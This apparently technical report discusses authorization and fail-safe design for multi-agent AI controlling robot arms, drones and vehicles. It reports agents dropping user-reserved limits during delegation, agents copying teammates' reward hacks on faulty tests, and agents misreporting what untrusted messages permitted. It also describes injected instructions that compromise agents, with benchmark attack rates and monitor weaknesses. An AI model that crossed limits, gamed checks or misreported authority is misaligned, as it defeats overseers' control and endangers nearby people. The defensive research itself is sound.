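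AI agents are easier than compilers to trick into misusing their permissions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers generally don't train models to question whether the sender of an instruction was authorized to give it. The instruction may also arrive inside an email or a document, and the same model may obey one wording and ignore another. Kernel capabilities like those in seL4 would prevent the planning agent from accessing the arm's driver, but they would not stop it from asking the motion agent to move the arm.

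### How far a compromised agent can reach

Ranathunga and colleagues judge the harm of a compromise by the most capable agent it reaches. By that measure, the arm cell's topic rules show how bad each compromise could be. The table assumes that each agent believes what it reads.

| Compromised agent | Agents that read its messages | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Motion | Any movement or grip the motion agent may command |
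| Vision | Planning, motion | Any movement or grip the motion agent may command |
| Motion | None | Any movement or grip the motion agent may command |
| Maintenance | None | A speed limit between 100 and 250 mm/s, set with the arm parked |

Three of the four agents have the same worst result if compromised, although only one of them has permission to move anything. The maintenance agent is the exception because no other agent reads its messages. Compromising the vision agent is more dangerous than compromising the maintenance agent, even though the vision agent has no permission to change any setting. If an installer added a shared chat channel to help the agents coordinate, a planted service note could pass from the maintenance agent to the motion agent, and all four agents would have the same worst result.

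### Three ways to check a request that came through another agent

The engine can check only the last sender, which allowed the movement described at the start of this section. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same failure in an office. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment, and the agent passes it to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had only allowed reading. The payment service receives a valid credential from the finance agent and pays, because it can verify who is calling but not what the user permitted two steps earlier.

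A stricter engine can intersect the permissions of everyone in the chain, so that a request goes through only if every participant could have made it. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, builds a formal model on this rule. In simplified notation, the permissions S of the agent at step *i* are

S(*i*) = S(*i* − 1) ∩ role(*i*)

where role(*i*) is what that agent's own role allows. Lists of forbidden combinations go the other way and accumulate at each step. Muruaga proves that an agent further down the chain can never affect more than the agent before it. An intersection can only remove permissions, and each agent also inherits the record of how much of the shared budget its predecessors have used.

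In the arm cell, this rule would prevent the agents from moving parts. A supervisor may do anything, the planning agent may only stop the arm, and the motion agent may move, grip and stop, so the only permission all three share is stopping. To get the parts moved, the operator would have to give the planning agent permission to move the arm. The planning agent, which reads customers' orders, could then send movement commands itself.

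The remaining option is for a person to issue a grant that agents can narrow and pass on but never widen, a rule called attenuation. The supervisor's grant might allow moving and gripping between tray 3 and the conveyor, at up to 200 mm/s, for the next ten minutes. The planning agent could lower the speed to 150 mm/s for fragile parts before passing the grant on. The engine would allow a request that falls within both the narrowed grant and the motion agent's own permissions. The planning agent's movement permissions would not affect the decision.

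This works because permission to assign a task differs from permission to carry it out. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) illustrates this distinction with an example about a company's accounts, where an agent may delegate one document search but not another. In the arm cell, the planning agent needs permission to assign tray jobs, and the permission table should have a column for that permission.

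| Request from the motion agent | Last sender only | Intersection | Supervisor's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move over tray 3, as the supervisor ordered | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| Move over tray 5, which only a compromised planning agent wants | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Keep moving over tray 3 after the job is finished | Allow | Refuse | Allow until the grant runs out |

The last row is a reason to limit the number of movements as well as the time.

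### Limits that disappear when agents delegate

Agents also lose track of a person's limits when nobody is attacking them. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 office tasks in which the user reserves some actions. For example, the user asks the agents to prepare a batch of payments but issue none until the user approves. On average across five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks. The rate was 11.7% when supervising agents divided the work among other agents, although these teams also completed more tasks (97.1%, compared with about 86% for a single agent). Among these teams, the rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three.

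The leading agent dropped more than 70% of the lost limits at the first handover, when it restated the task. Whether an agent then crossed the limit depended on the model doing the work. Teams with supervisors took reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks when GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role, and in 24.9% when Sol led and the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano did the work. Robots are likely to have a similar arrangement, with a large model planning in a data centre and a small one running on board.

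Xu and colleagues compared two remedies in which a separate model turned the user's request into one rule for each tool. One remedy kept these rules outside the team and checked every tool call against them. The other passed the rules from agent to agent, and each agent could narrow them.

The rules the agents carried stopped every reserved action, but they also blocked up to 54.5% of the calls needed for the tasks and cut completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. The delegating agents could not foresee what later steps would require, so they narrowed the permissions too far. Checking against the original request reduced reserved actions with every combination of models and lowered completion by only 1.6 points on average. Some reserved actions still got through, partly because the test automatically approved every call that the rules would have referred to a person.

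This is a strong argument for keeping the supervisor's grant in the policy engine. The agents would then pass on only a job number, which the engine would use to look up the grant. The planning agent could still lower a speed or remove a tray from the job, but only by choosing from a few options that engineers had tested, and the engine would apply the change.

### AgentCap's grants, lifetimes and budgets

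*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, November 2026) describes a permission system for software agents that puts many of these ideas into a policy language. A policy engine issues a signed token for each approved tool call, and a gateway checks the token before the call goes through. The sample policy includes a grant for sending money, which the right-hand column below adapts to the arm cell.

| Term | Sending money | Moving the arm |
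|---|---|---|
| Resource | Transfers from a bank account | The arm, tray 3 and the conveyor |
| Permitted purposes | Pay a bill, send a payment | Load the conveyor |
| Prerequisite | A valid token for reading the balance | A valid token for reading the light curtain |
| Lifetime | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Budget | 1 call | 20 movements |
| Argument to trace | The recipient | The target position |
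| Minimum trust score | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The engine traces the listed argument to its source and refuses the call if the value comes only from untrusted content. This would block a call whose target position was copied from a service note. A movement that starts in the 29th second continues after its token expires, so the controller still has to check conditions while the arm moves.

A separate rule lists permissions that one agent may not hold at the same time. In the arm cell, these could be moving the arm and changing its speed limit. Such lists have to be complete. Using the same idea, Muruaga blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks in one benchmark, but 39.9% succeeded after a single forbidden pair was removed. AgentCap includes a program that checks every pair of permissions before deployment. In a customer-service policy, the program also found the opposite mistake, a permission to delete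 customers that no agent could obtain because two rules conflicted.

When an agent delegates a token, the new token must keep the same action and resource as its parent. It cannot allow more calls or expire later than the parent, and it must allow fewer further delegations. The sample policy lets a supervising agent delegate to a worker and limits the chain to three steps. For each call, the gateway follows the signatures back to the token the engine issued, and the call fails if any token in the chain has been cancelled.

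The arm cell would need to change these rules in three places:

- An agent can delegate only a token it holds, and it can use that token itself. The planning agent would therefore need a token for moving the arm, which brings back the problem with intersection. The gateway could fix this by accepting movement tokens only from the motion agent.
- A token for every tray cannot become a token for tray 3, because delegation leaves the resource unchanged.
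- A rule that compares each new budget only with its parent's does not limit the total. An agent with 20 movements could pass 20 to each of two workers, so the gateway should count every movement against the original grant.

The trust score would also need care. It starts at 0.8 by default. Each refusal or other anomaly multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. A single refusal lowers the starting score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal results in a row before it can obtain a token that requires 0.8. Three anomalies in a row lower the starting score to 0.27, and the sample policy then cancels all the agent's permissions. Models in the ROSClaw tests sometimes repeated a blocked command, so an agent in the arm cell could lose all its permissions within seconds. The arm cell's policy should let the agent keep its permission to stop the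 arm.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another set of tasks with planted instructions.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, before | With AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, before | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
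| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

With no attack, task completion fell by 2.0 to 7.2 points. These are good results, and the researchers fixed the policies before the tests. However, they wrote the policies using descriptions of the users' tasks, which a factory with a fixed list of jobs could also do. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o either changed only the agent's written reply or used an argument or data field that the policy did not cover.

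The evidence about delegation comes from small scripted scenarios, because both benchmarks in the table use single agents. In these scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated token or reuse it in an unrelated session.

### Permissions for one tray

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes another system for software agents, which can express the narrower resources that AgentCap's delegation rules leave out. The paper addresses the problem that an agent with access to a calendar usually has access to all of it, so an agent that has to find room for a meeting could delete other events. In AC4A, a permission pairs an action with a set of resources, such as reading the events of one month. The resources form a tree in which a year contains its months.

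Before each call, AC4A works out which permissions the call needs and subtracts the ones the agent has. The call goes through only if nothing is left. Suppose the motion agent may move over tray 3 and over the conveyor, and asks to go from one to the other:

needed {tray 3, gap, conveyor} − held {tray 3, conveyor} = {gap}

The engine refuses because the path crosses the gap between them, where the technician stands. The remainder also shows the operator which permission is missing.

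The engine could use the same subtraction to check a delegation, taking the parent grant away from the new one. If nothing is left, the new grant is no wider than its parent. The planning agent, with permission for every tray, could therefore pass on permission for tray 3. If an agent with permission for only tray 3 tried to grant access to every tray, the subtraction would leave all the other trays, and the engine would reject the grant.

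AC4A relies on each application to list correctly what a call needs. If a calendar application lists only January for a call that also reads half of February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit. For a robot arm, the list has to include all the space the arm passes through, which requires a geometric calculation. Overlapping permissions can also mislead an operator, because cancelling the permission for tray 3 changes nothing if the agent still has a permission that covers every tray.

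Sharma and Grossman offer several ways to handle a refusal. The agent can ask the user for the missing permission or look for a way around it. In a mode called YOLO, a language model grants whatever permission was missing and the agent tries again. They say this mode offers no security beyond a log, and a robot arm should never run in it.

### What common agent frameworks leave out

Developers usually build teams of agents on an existing framework. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined what four widely used frameworks provide by default. They assumed that an attacker fully controls an agent's model and listed eight requirements for limiting the damage. Among other things, every permission should trace back to a person, each handover should only narrow it, a token should be useless to anyone who steals it, and something other than the model should enforce the rules.

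LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, met one fully and five partly, but had no rule for narrowing permissions at each handover. The researchers ran an attack scenario only on LangGraph. They assessed CrewAI and AutoGen by reading their code, and the protocol by reading its specification. None of the three frameworks claims to control permissions, so the missing controls are a gap for developers to fill rather than a bug.

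Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product for filling the gap they report. Their finding is still fairly credible, because anyone can inspect the frameworks and a separate audit they cite reached the same conclusion about LangGraph.

The researchers also wrote a small permission broker and simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. By default, agents shared one broad credential, so a compromised agent could take all 8,100 actions. With the broker, it could take an average of 1.5. The size of this difference isn't very informative, because the broker allows exactly what someone delegated and the researchers chose the number of possible actions. It is more useful to know that each tool a company adds gives a compromised agent more possible actions under the shared credential, but not with the broker. The researchers have not released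 the broker's code or tested it with a live model.

One of the researchers' own attacks succeeded in using a stolen token. The broker ties each token to its holder's identity, but an attacker who can also present that identity can use the token. In the arm cell, agents that share a certificate could use each other's tokens.

### Refusing one use without stopping the work

Dantuluri and Sundi did not measure how much permitted work their broker would block, and a broker that refused everything would have passed all their attack tests. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, propose a test that such a broker would fail. Each test pairs a forbidden use with a permitted use that the task requires, and the system scores a point only if it handles both correctly:

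score = (1 − *D*) × *A*

*D* is 1 if the forbidden use happens, and *A* is 1 if the permitted use is completed. For the arm cell, the two uses could be opening the gripper over the tray and opening it over the conveyor. An engine that intersects permissions along the chain would refuse both and score zero. In the researchers' tests, filters that checked only whether content looked sensitive also scored zero, because the permitted and forbidden values looked alike. Systems that tracked each value separately and enforced its permission scored about 99%.

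They also tested what happens when several agents each contribute a harmless piece of something forbidden, such as half of an access code. When a checker examined each message separately, 413 of 480 forbidden actions went ahead. When it examined the pieces together, none did. Both methods allowed 459 of 480 permitted uses. An enforcement point just before the arm's controller can already check the pieces together, because it receives the finished command even if one agent chose the direction and another the distance.

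Another result supports keeping the record of permissions away from the agents. In 676 of 840 delegation runs, at least one agent misreported what an untrusted message claimed to permit or how much authority the message had. When ordinary software recorded where each message came from and a separate model handled only the permission, every selected action followed the policy.

Zhang and colleagues tested their control with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 24 tasks adapted from AgentDojo. Forbidden actions fell from 21 to none. Completed tasks rose from 9 to 21 because forbidden actions no longer spoiled tasks that were otherwise finished. The agents made the exact permitted call in only 5 of the 24 tasks with or without the control, so it did not make them better at the work itself.

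### Software teams and machines

All the delegation tests so far used software tasks. Some of the designs are easier to use in the arm cell than in those tasks, and others are harder.

| | Software agents | Arm cell or drone |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | A few to hundreds, some of them created during the task | A handful, usually fixed at installation |
| Changes to permissions | With each new request | With each job, from a list written in advance |
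| Reversibility | Drafts are harmless, but most final actions are permanent | Even preparation moves the machine |
| Time for a check | Small beside the seconds a model takes | Small for each request, but too long for some control loops |
| Identity service | Nearly always reachable | May be out of reach for minutes |

The arm cell benefits most from its small, fixed number of agents. With four agents, an engineer can list and test every permitted handover, so the cell hardly needs a general system for handover chains of any length.

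The office tasks and the arm's job differ less in reversibility than one might expect. Xu and colleagues classed 99% of the reserved actions in their office tasks as irreversible; a sent email, for example, can't be taken back. But an agent can write the email and leave it for a person to approve, whereas the arm has to enter the tray to pick up a part, so the supervisor must approve the job before the preparation starts.

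Checking a delegation is fast enough for requests from agents. AgentCap verified a three-step delegation chain in about 0.15 ms, and Muruaga's full set of checks took at most 0.24 ms in 99% of cases. A machine's controller may be much slower than the computers in those tests, but the engine checks the chain once per request rather than in every control cycle.

A drone can verify the signature on an AgentCap token without contacting the engine that issued it, but if it loses contact with the identity service, it cannot learn that someone has cancelled the token. A 30-second lifetime limits how long a cancelled token keeps working, but a drone that loses radio contact for two minutes would lose its permission to fly while still in the air. A ten-minute lifetime would let the drone keep flying, but an attacker might also keep using a cancelled token for up to ten minutes. One solution is to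 give different commands different lifetimes, so that permission to start a new task expires quickly while permission to land lasts for the whole flight.

Budgets and logs have the same difficulty. Two drones that cannot contact each other could each use up their entire shared budget, so the operator should divide it before they take off. Muruaga's design refuses any action when it cannot reach the log. That is sensible for a bank transfer, but a drone needs its log on board. The arm cell's policy engine can run on a computer inside the cell, so a failure of the factory's network would not affect it.

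Cancelling a permission also has to affect work already under way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of agents that keep running after the agent that started them has been shut down. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) proposes rechecking the whole chain after a security event and restricting only the affected branch. If the planning agent turned out to be compromised, the engine would cancel the jobs that agent had assigned, including the one in progress, and leave the maintenance agent's permissions unchanged.

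### Whether one agent can approve another

Many of these designs sometimes need a person's approval, which can be slow. To avoid the delay, a designer might let a second agent approve instead. For example, the motion agent could be allowed to exceed 200 mm/s only if the planning agent agrees.

Agents cannot gain a permission by agreeing with each other. If the supervisor permits speeds only up to 200 mm/s, two agents that agree on 240 mm/s still have no authority to command it. An agent whose approval is required can therefore only block commands that would otherwise be allowed, much like the language model judges discussed earlier.

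The value of a second approval depends on whether the two agents fail on the same requests. If each lets through 7% of bad requests and their errors are independent, both will let through about 0.5%. In general, the chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *when the first has failed*. In the arm cell, both agents rely on the vision agent's report of where the parts and people are. If that report is wrong, both are likely to be wrong, and the second approval adds almost nothing.

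Agents can also influence each other directly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy the test and required agents to report a task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

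If two agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, both would cheat about 0.5% of the time. If the second agent always saw the first agent's accepted cheat, both would cheat about 6.6% of the time, roughly 13 times as often.

Vaid also tested an AI reviewer that used the same model as the workers. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the shared record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 workers who saw them went on to cheat. Other agents can therefore learn from a refusal what to try. In the arm cell, the engine should send the reason for a refusal only to the agent that made the request. This precaution is unproven because Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

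Cheating also spread without any approval. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. Three rounds after it first spread, the rate was 12% with warnings and 30% without. But once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

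Another experiment complicates the earlier advice to show agents the engine's rules. When agents working alone read that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record without that sentence. Showing an agent a speed limit is still safe, because any command that satisfies the limit is slow enough. A rule such as "the arm may move when the vision agent reports a clear tray" is riskier to show, because the report can be false, and an agent that knows the rule has a reason to get the report instead of checking whether the tray is clear.

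These were all coding tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. No one has shown that a robot's agents copy each other's unsafe movements. Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An approving agent in the arm cell should therefore use a different model from the agent it checks, and it should read the light curtain itself.

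## What the hardware does when a command is refused

When a policy engine refuses a command, the machine carries on with whatever it was doing. A robot arm usually stands still between movements, so a refusal leaves it standing still. A delivery robot rolling towards a kerb needs its next steering command, and keeps rolling if the engine refuses it. Refusing every command that nobody has permitted is therefore safe only when the machine can safely carry on without it.

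### A braking command held back for one second

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and that it could not brake hard enough, within its limits, to avoid one. The system was designed not to brake in an emergency if braking would only make a collision less severe, and it relied on the human operator to take over. The operator was looking down until about a second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

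IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a feature of Uber's self-driving car called "action suppression", which delayed any planned braking by one second so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms.

A rough calculation shows the effect of that one-second delay. A car travelling at 39 mph covers 21 metres in 1.2 seconds. Suppose its brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow it by 7 metres per second every second. If it brakes immediately, it hits the pedestrian at about 20 mph, with roughly a quarter of its original kinetic energy. If it waits a second first, the brakes respond only after the impact.

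The rule had a reasonable purpose, because needless hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. But its designers gave more weight to the harm of a wrong braking command than to the harm of blocking a right one. A policy engine would make the same mistake if it sent a late braking command to a person or a language model for approval. The car also had an independent backup, a factory-fitted system for avoiding or softening collisions with pedestrians, but it was designed to switch off while Uber's software was being tested.

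### Safe states and watchdogs

Engineers have to choose a safe state for each machine, and sometimes for each job the machine does. The choices below are illustrations.

| Machine | Reasonable safe state |
|---|---|
| Robot arm | Stopped, with brakes holding the arm and any load |
| Car on a motorway | Slowing down and pulling over |
| Quadcopter drone | Hovering, then landing before the battery runs out |
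| Fixed-wing aircraft | Turning at a constant height inside its permitted area |
| Pump that gives extra pain relief on request | No extra dose |
| Pump that keeps up a patient's blood pressure | A preset rate, with an alarm |

The two pumps could be the same hardware. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses the first as an example of a device that must stay safe whatever its user does, because a patient in pain may keep asking for a potentially lethal drug. Refusing those requests protects the patient. If the second pump stopped whenever the engine refused a command, the patient's blood pressure could collapse.

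The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers pumps that automatically adjust drug delivery based on a patient's measurements. According to the consultancy RegDesk, the guidance uses the term "fallback mode" for the state such a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating normally.

The machine also needs a way to reach its safe state when commands stop arriving. This is usually a watchdog, a timer that a working program has to keep resetting. If the program crashes or loses its connection, the timer runs out and the hardware goes to the safe state by itself. With a half-second watchdog, a wheeled robot moving at 1 metre per second rolls at most half a metre before it starts to brake.

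Watchdog timers are harder to use with AI agents because a model may take several seconds to produce each command. A half-second watchdog on the agent's own messages would constantly stop the robot. A better design has the agent send commands that end by themselves, such as "go to this point", and has the watchdog monitor the program that turns them into motor commands.

The policy engine can also accidentally defeat a watchdog. If the engine refuses every command but keeps sending heartbeat signals, a controller that monitors only those signals will never detect that it has no valid instructions. The controller therefore needs one timer for the engine's heartbeat and another for the time since the last valid command. Neither timer protects against a compromised agent that sends bad commands on time.

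### Stop commands open to every agent

If every agent can stop the arm, any of them can halt production. To limit the disruption without removing that permission, the operator can have the engine log which agent sent each stop and alert a person when one agent sends several. Restarting should need a separate permission. Otherwise, a compromised agent could cancel a stop that another agent had sent for good reason.

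An agent's stop command should be separate from the emergency stop, the red button that people press. The button's circuit should work even if the engine, the network and all four agents have failed. Cutting the power immediately may cause an arm without adequate brakes to sag or drop its load, so machine designers distinguish between cutting power at once, braking first and then cutting power, and braking with the power left on.

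"Stop" is a dangerous command in a moving vehicle. If every agent in a car could brake hard, a compromised entertainment system could cause a pile-up. Every agent should instead be able to request the safe state, and a trusted controller should decide how to reach it, such as by slowing gently and pulling over.

### The Simplex design

That trusted controller is the central part of Simplex, a design that Sha developed for systems whose best software is too complex to verify. A complex controller normally runs the machine. A small decision program switches to the trusted one, which is simple and verified, when the complex one is about to put the machine in a state from which the trusted one could not recover.

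The decision program rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the complex controller's other commands, without having to determine whether they are correct. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight software was new and sophisticated, while its secondary software used control laws from the 747, which had over 25 years of service. Under the normal software, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary software can handle.

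Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, call the set of states from which the backup can guarantee recovery the recoverable region. If *R* is that region, *x* is the machine's state and *T* is how far ahead the program looks, the switching condition is:

keep the complex controller only if *x*(now + *T*) is in *R*

*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) requires the backup to return the machine to its normal operating region by a deadline and to keep it within the larger safe region on the way.

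The condition limits how long a check can take. Suppose the arm's workspace ends 400 mm from the centre of the tray, and the arm is moving outwards at 250 mm/s. The controller checks every 50 ms, and the brakes respond 50 ms after a check, so the arm may travel 25 mm before it begins to slow. If it then slows at 1 m/s², it needs another 31 mm to stop. The backup must take over by 344 mm from the centre. If the check took three seconds, as it does with some language model judges, the arm would need 781 mm to stop, so it could not safely move outwards at that speed even from the centre of the tray.

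Simplex complements the policy engine by protecting people from dangerous commands sent by authorized agents and by giving the machine something to do after a refusal. It does not check who sent a command, so it would let a compromised planning agent send a delivery robot to the wrong room, provided the robot drove there safely. The backup must be isolated from the agents, and seL4 provides that kind of isolation.

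### A learned controller on a pavement robot

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Simplex on a wheeled robot meant to deliver parcels. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The backup was a simple path-following controller in two versions, one that could recover from a wider range of positions and one that usually got back to the path sooner.

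The recoverable region takes too long to calculate while driving, so the researchers divided the possible path curves into ranges and calculated a region for each beforehand, which took about 100 minutes for each version. While the robot drives, the decision program estimates how sharply the path bends and looks up whether the predicted position lies in the matching regions. It returns control to the complex controller only once the robot is close to the path again, which prevents rapid switching between controllers.

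The program ran every 50 ms. In a simulation that used the same equations as the calculation, looking one step ahead was enough. The researchers repeatedly reversed the complex controller's steering commands, and the robot never strayed more than 1 metre in 4,000 runs. On the real robot, looking one step ahead was not nearly enough. The table totals their results for three circular paths and three choices of backup.

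| Look-ahead | Times the backup took over | Times the robot went beyond 1 m | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 250 ms | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 500 ms | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 750 ms | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits, so the real robot took longer to recover than calculated. The formal guarantee covered only the simplified robot, so the researchers had to find the right margin by experiment. Even the last row does not prove that 750 ms is enough, because with 70 takeovers the true failure rate could still be about 4%. A longer look-ahead also makes the backup take over earlier, which gives the complex controller less freedom.

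The researchers then used a neural network trained to imitate a human driver as the complex controller, with a look-ahead of 600 ms. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. Apart from at the start and end of the route, the backup took over about once per run, for about a second at most. The runs show that the design can supervise a learned controller without constantly interrupting it, but they did not test a controller designed to leave the path.

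Over nearly 82,000 decisions, the average time was 0.028 ms. The slowest decision took 4.13 ms, which is well within 50 ms but almost 150 times the average, and the researchers have not yet explained the gap. The robot also had a desktop-class processor. For systems built on large AI models, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also proposes switching to a verified controller, using a prediction that must finish within the available computing time.

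### Blending commands on an F-16

Abrupt switching can be unpleasant or dangerous in a fast aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe Guardrails, which mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The backup manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant height. Guardrails continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began that turn now. The safety margin *h* is the smallest margin the aircraft would have during the turn, and it also accounts for whether the aircraft would finish the turn within the time allowed. The weight is λ = e^(−β*h*), where β sets how early the system steps in. If there is no margin left, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. If *h* were measured in seconds and β were 1, the backup would have 5% of the control with three seconds of margin and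 37% with one second.

In September 2024, the researchers tested Guardrails on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot tried to break the limits, for example a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between those altitudes. In a separate test with a 4 g limit, the measured force briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft lagged behind its commands. The aircraft can also fly under an AI pilot, but these flights did not test one.

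Jäger and colleagues point out that blending can make two reasonable commands partly cancel out. If an agent steers left around a pole and the backup steers right, the averaged command steers straight into it. The F-16 design avoids this at the boundary, where the backup has full control.

### The aviation standard

The current aviation standard for such designs is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which ASTM's catalogue lists as active. It mainly concerns uncrewed aircraft and calls the approach run-time assurance. The "complex function" can be any component that has not gone through normal aviation checks, including machine learning. A safety monitor watches that component, and a switch hands control to a recovery function when the aircraft crosses a trigger threshold. The threshold lies inside the outer bounds, and the system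 has failed if the aircraft crosses those bounds.

Several of the requirements would suit the arm cell as well:

- Designers must account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.
- Exactly one source may control the output at any moment.
- The recovery function must be ready when the monitor selects it.
- If several monitors can disagree, an arbitrator must choose between them.

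The last requirement matters when a drone near its permitted ceiling is flying towards a hill, because one monitor would stop it climbing and another would make it climb. The designers should decide in advance that avoiding the ground comes first. The standard's example of run-time assurance is a system on US Air Force F-16s that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

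ASTM also allows a person to act as the recovery function, in which case the person's reaction time counts toward the time budget. The operator of the Tempe car had 1.2 seconds and took about a second to begin steering after looking up.

### Which check belongs in which loop

At 250 mm/s, the arm travels 750 mm while a model runs for three seconds, but 0.25 mm during a check that takes a millisecond. Reactive control, such as braking for a hand, generally needs a control loop that takes less than 100 ms. The checks therefore have to run at different speeds.

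| Loop | Typical time | Arm's travel at 250 mm/s | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Seconds to minutes | Metres | New jobs, exceptions, restarts |
| Language model | 0.5 to 3 seconds | 125 to 750 mm | Interpreting orders, planning, objecting to odd requests |
| Policy engine's rules | Under 1 ms to a few ms | Up to about 1 mm | Sender, permission, values, delegation, running totals |
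| Controller | 10 to 50 ms per cycle | 2.5 to 12.5 mm | Light curtain, lock, recoverable region, watchdogs |

The emergency stop and the maximum speed belong in hardware or firmware, below all of these layers. The policy engine needs to run its rules only when a request arrives, but the light curtain needs checking in every cycle.

A fast control loop should not wait for a slower one. If the controller needs approval from the policy engine before braking, a crash in the policy engine disables the brakes. The slower loops should set limits in advance, such as a lower speed for blue parts, and the fast loops should apply those limits without further approval.

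### When a person has to approve

A request for approval needs a deadline and an outcome for when nobody answers. If the machine is standing still, the engine can refuse the movement. If it is already moving, the deadline must leave enough time to reach the safe state. Suppose an agent asks to fly a drone out of its permitted area. The drone is flying at 10 metres per second, the edge is 300 metres away, and the drone needs 50 metres to stop. The operator has 25 seconds to answer before the drone must begin to brake. If an approval arrives after 26 seconds, the engine should treat the crossing as a new request.

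The number of requests matters as much as the deadline. If the arm issues one command a second and the engine refers one in 20 to a supervisor, the supervisor gets three requests a minute, or 1,440 in an eight-hour shift. At 15 seconds each, reviewing them takes 45 seconds of every minute. A supervisor with two such arms would have 90 seconds of work every minute. Requests would then time out, or the supervisor would start approving them without looking.

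There is little direct evidence on how well people approve agents' commands under such a load, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people watching for rare signals miss more of them after about half an hour. The FDA lists automation bias, the tendency to believe an automated system without checking, among the hazards of automated medical devices. The Tempe operator was supervising rather than approving commands, but the design also depended on a person paying attention at the right moment.

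Human approval is best kept for a few decisions that can wait, such as starting a new kind of job. It should never be the only protection against a hazard that develops quickly.

### What the authorities ask

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance, which explicitly covers AI agents, says that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

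That sentence comes from a table of risks and does not ban language models from factories. According to the guidance, they are likely to be used mostly in business systems, with simpler predictive models closer to the machinery. It recommends that operators limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop and ensure that every AI-enabled process can fall back to conventional automation or manual control. It also favors sending data out to the AI over giving the AI lasting access to the control network. NSA (2025), from another of the agencies, lists human involvement in critical decisions and fail-safe mechanisms among the main points.

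The arm cell would follow this guidance only in part. Fixed rules and the light curtain handle safety, but the motion agent has lasting access to the equipment, and no person approves each movement. Having a supervisor approve each job would bring the cell closer to the guidance. A language model that can only refuse commands seems compatible with the guidance, as long as nobody relies on the model to keep people safe.

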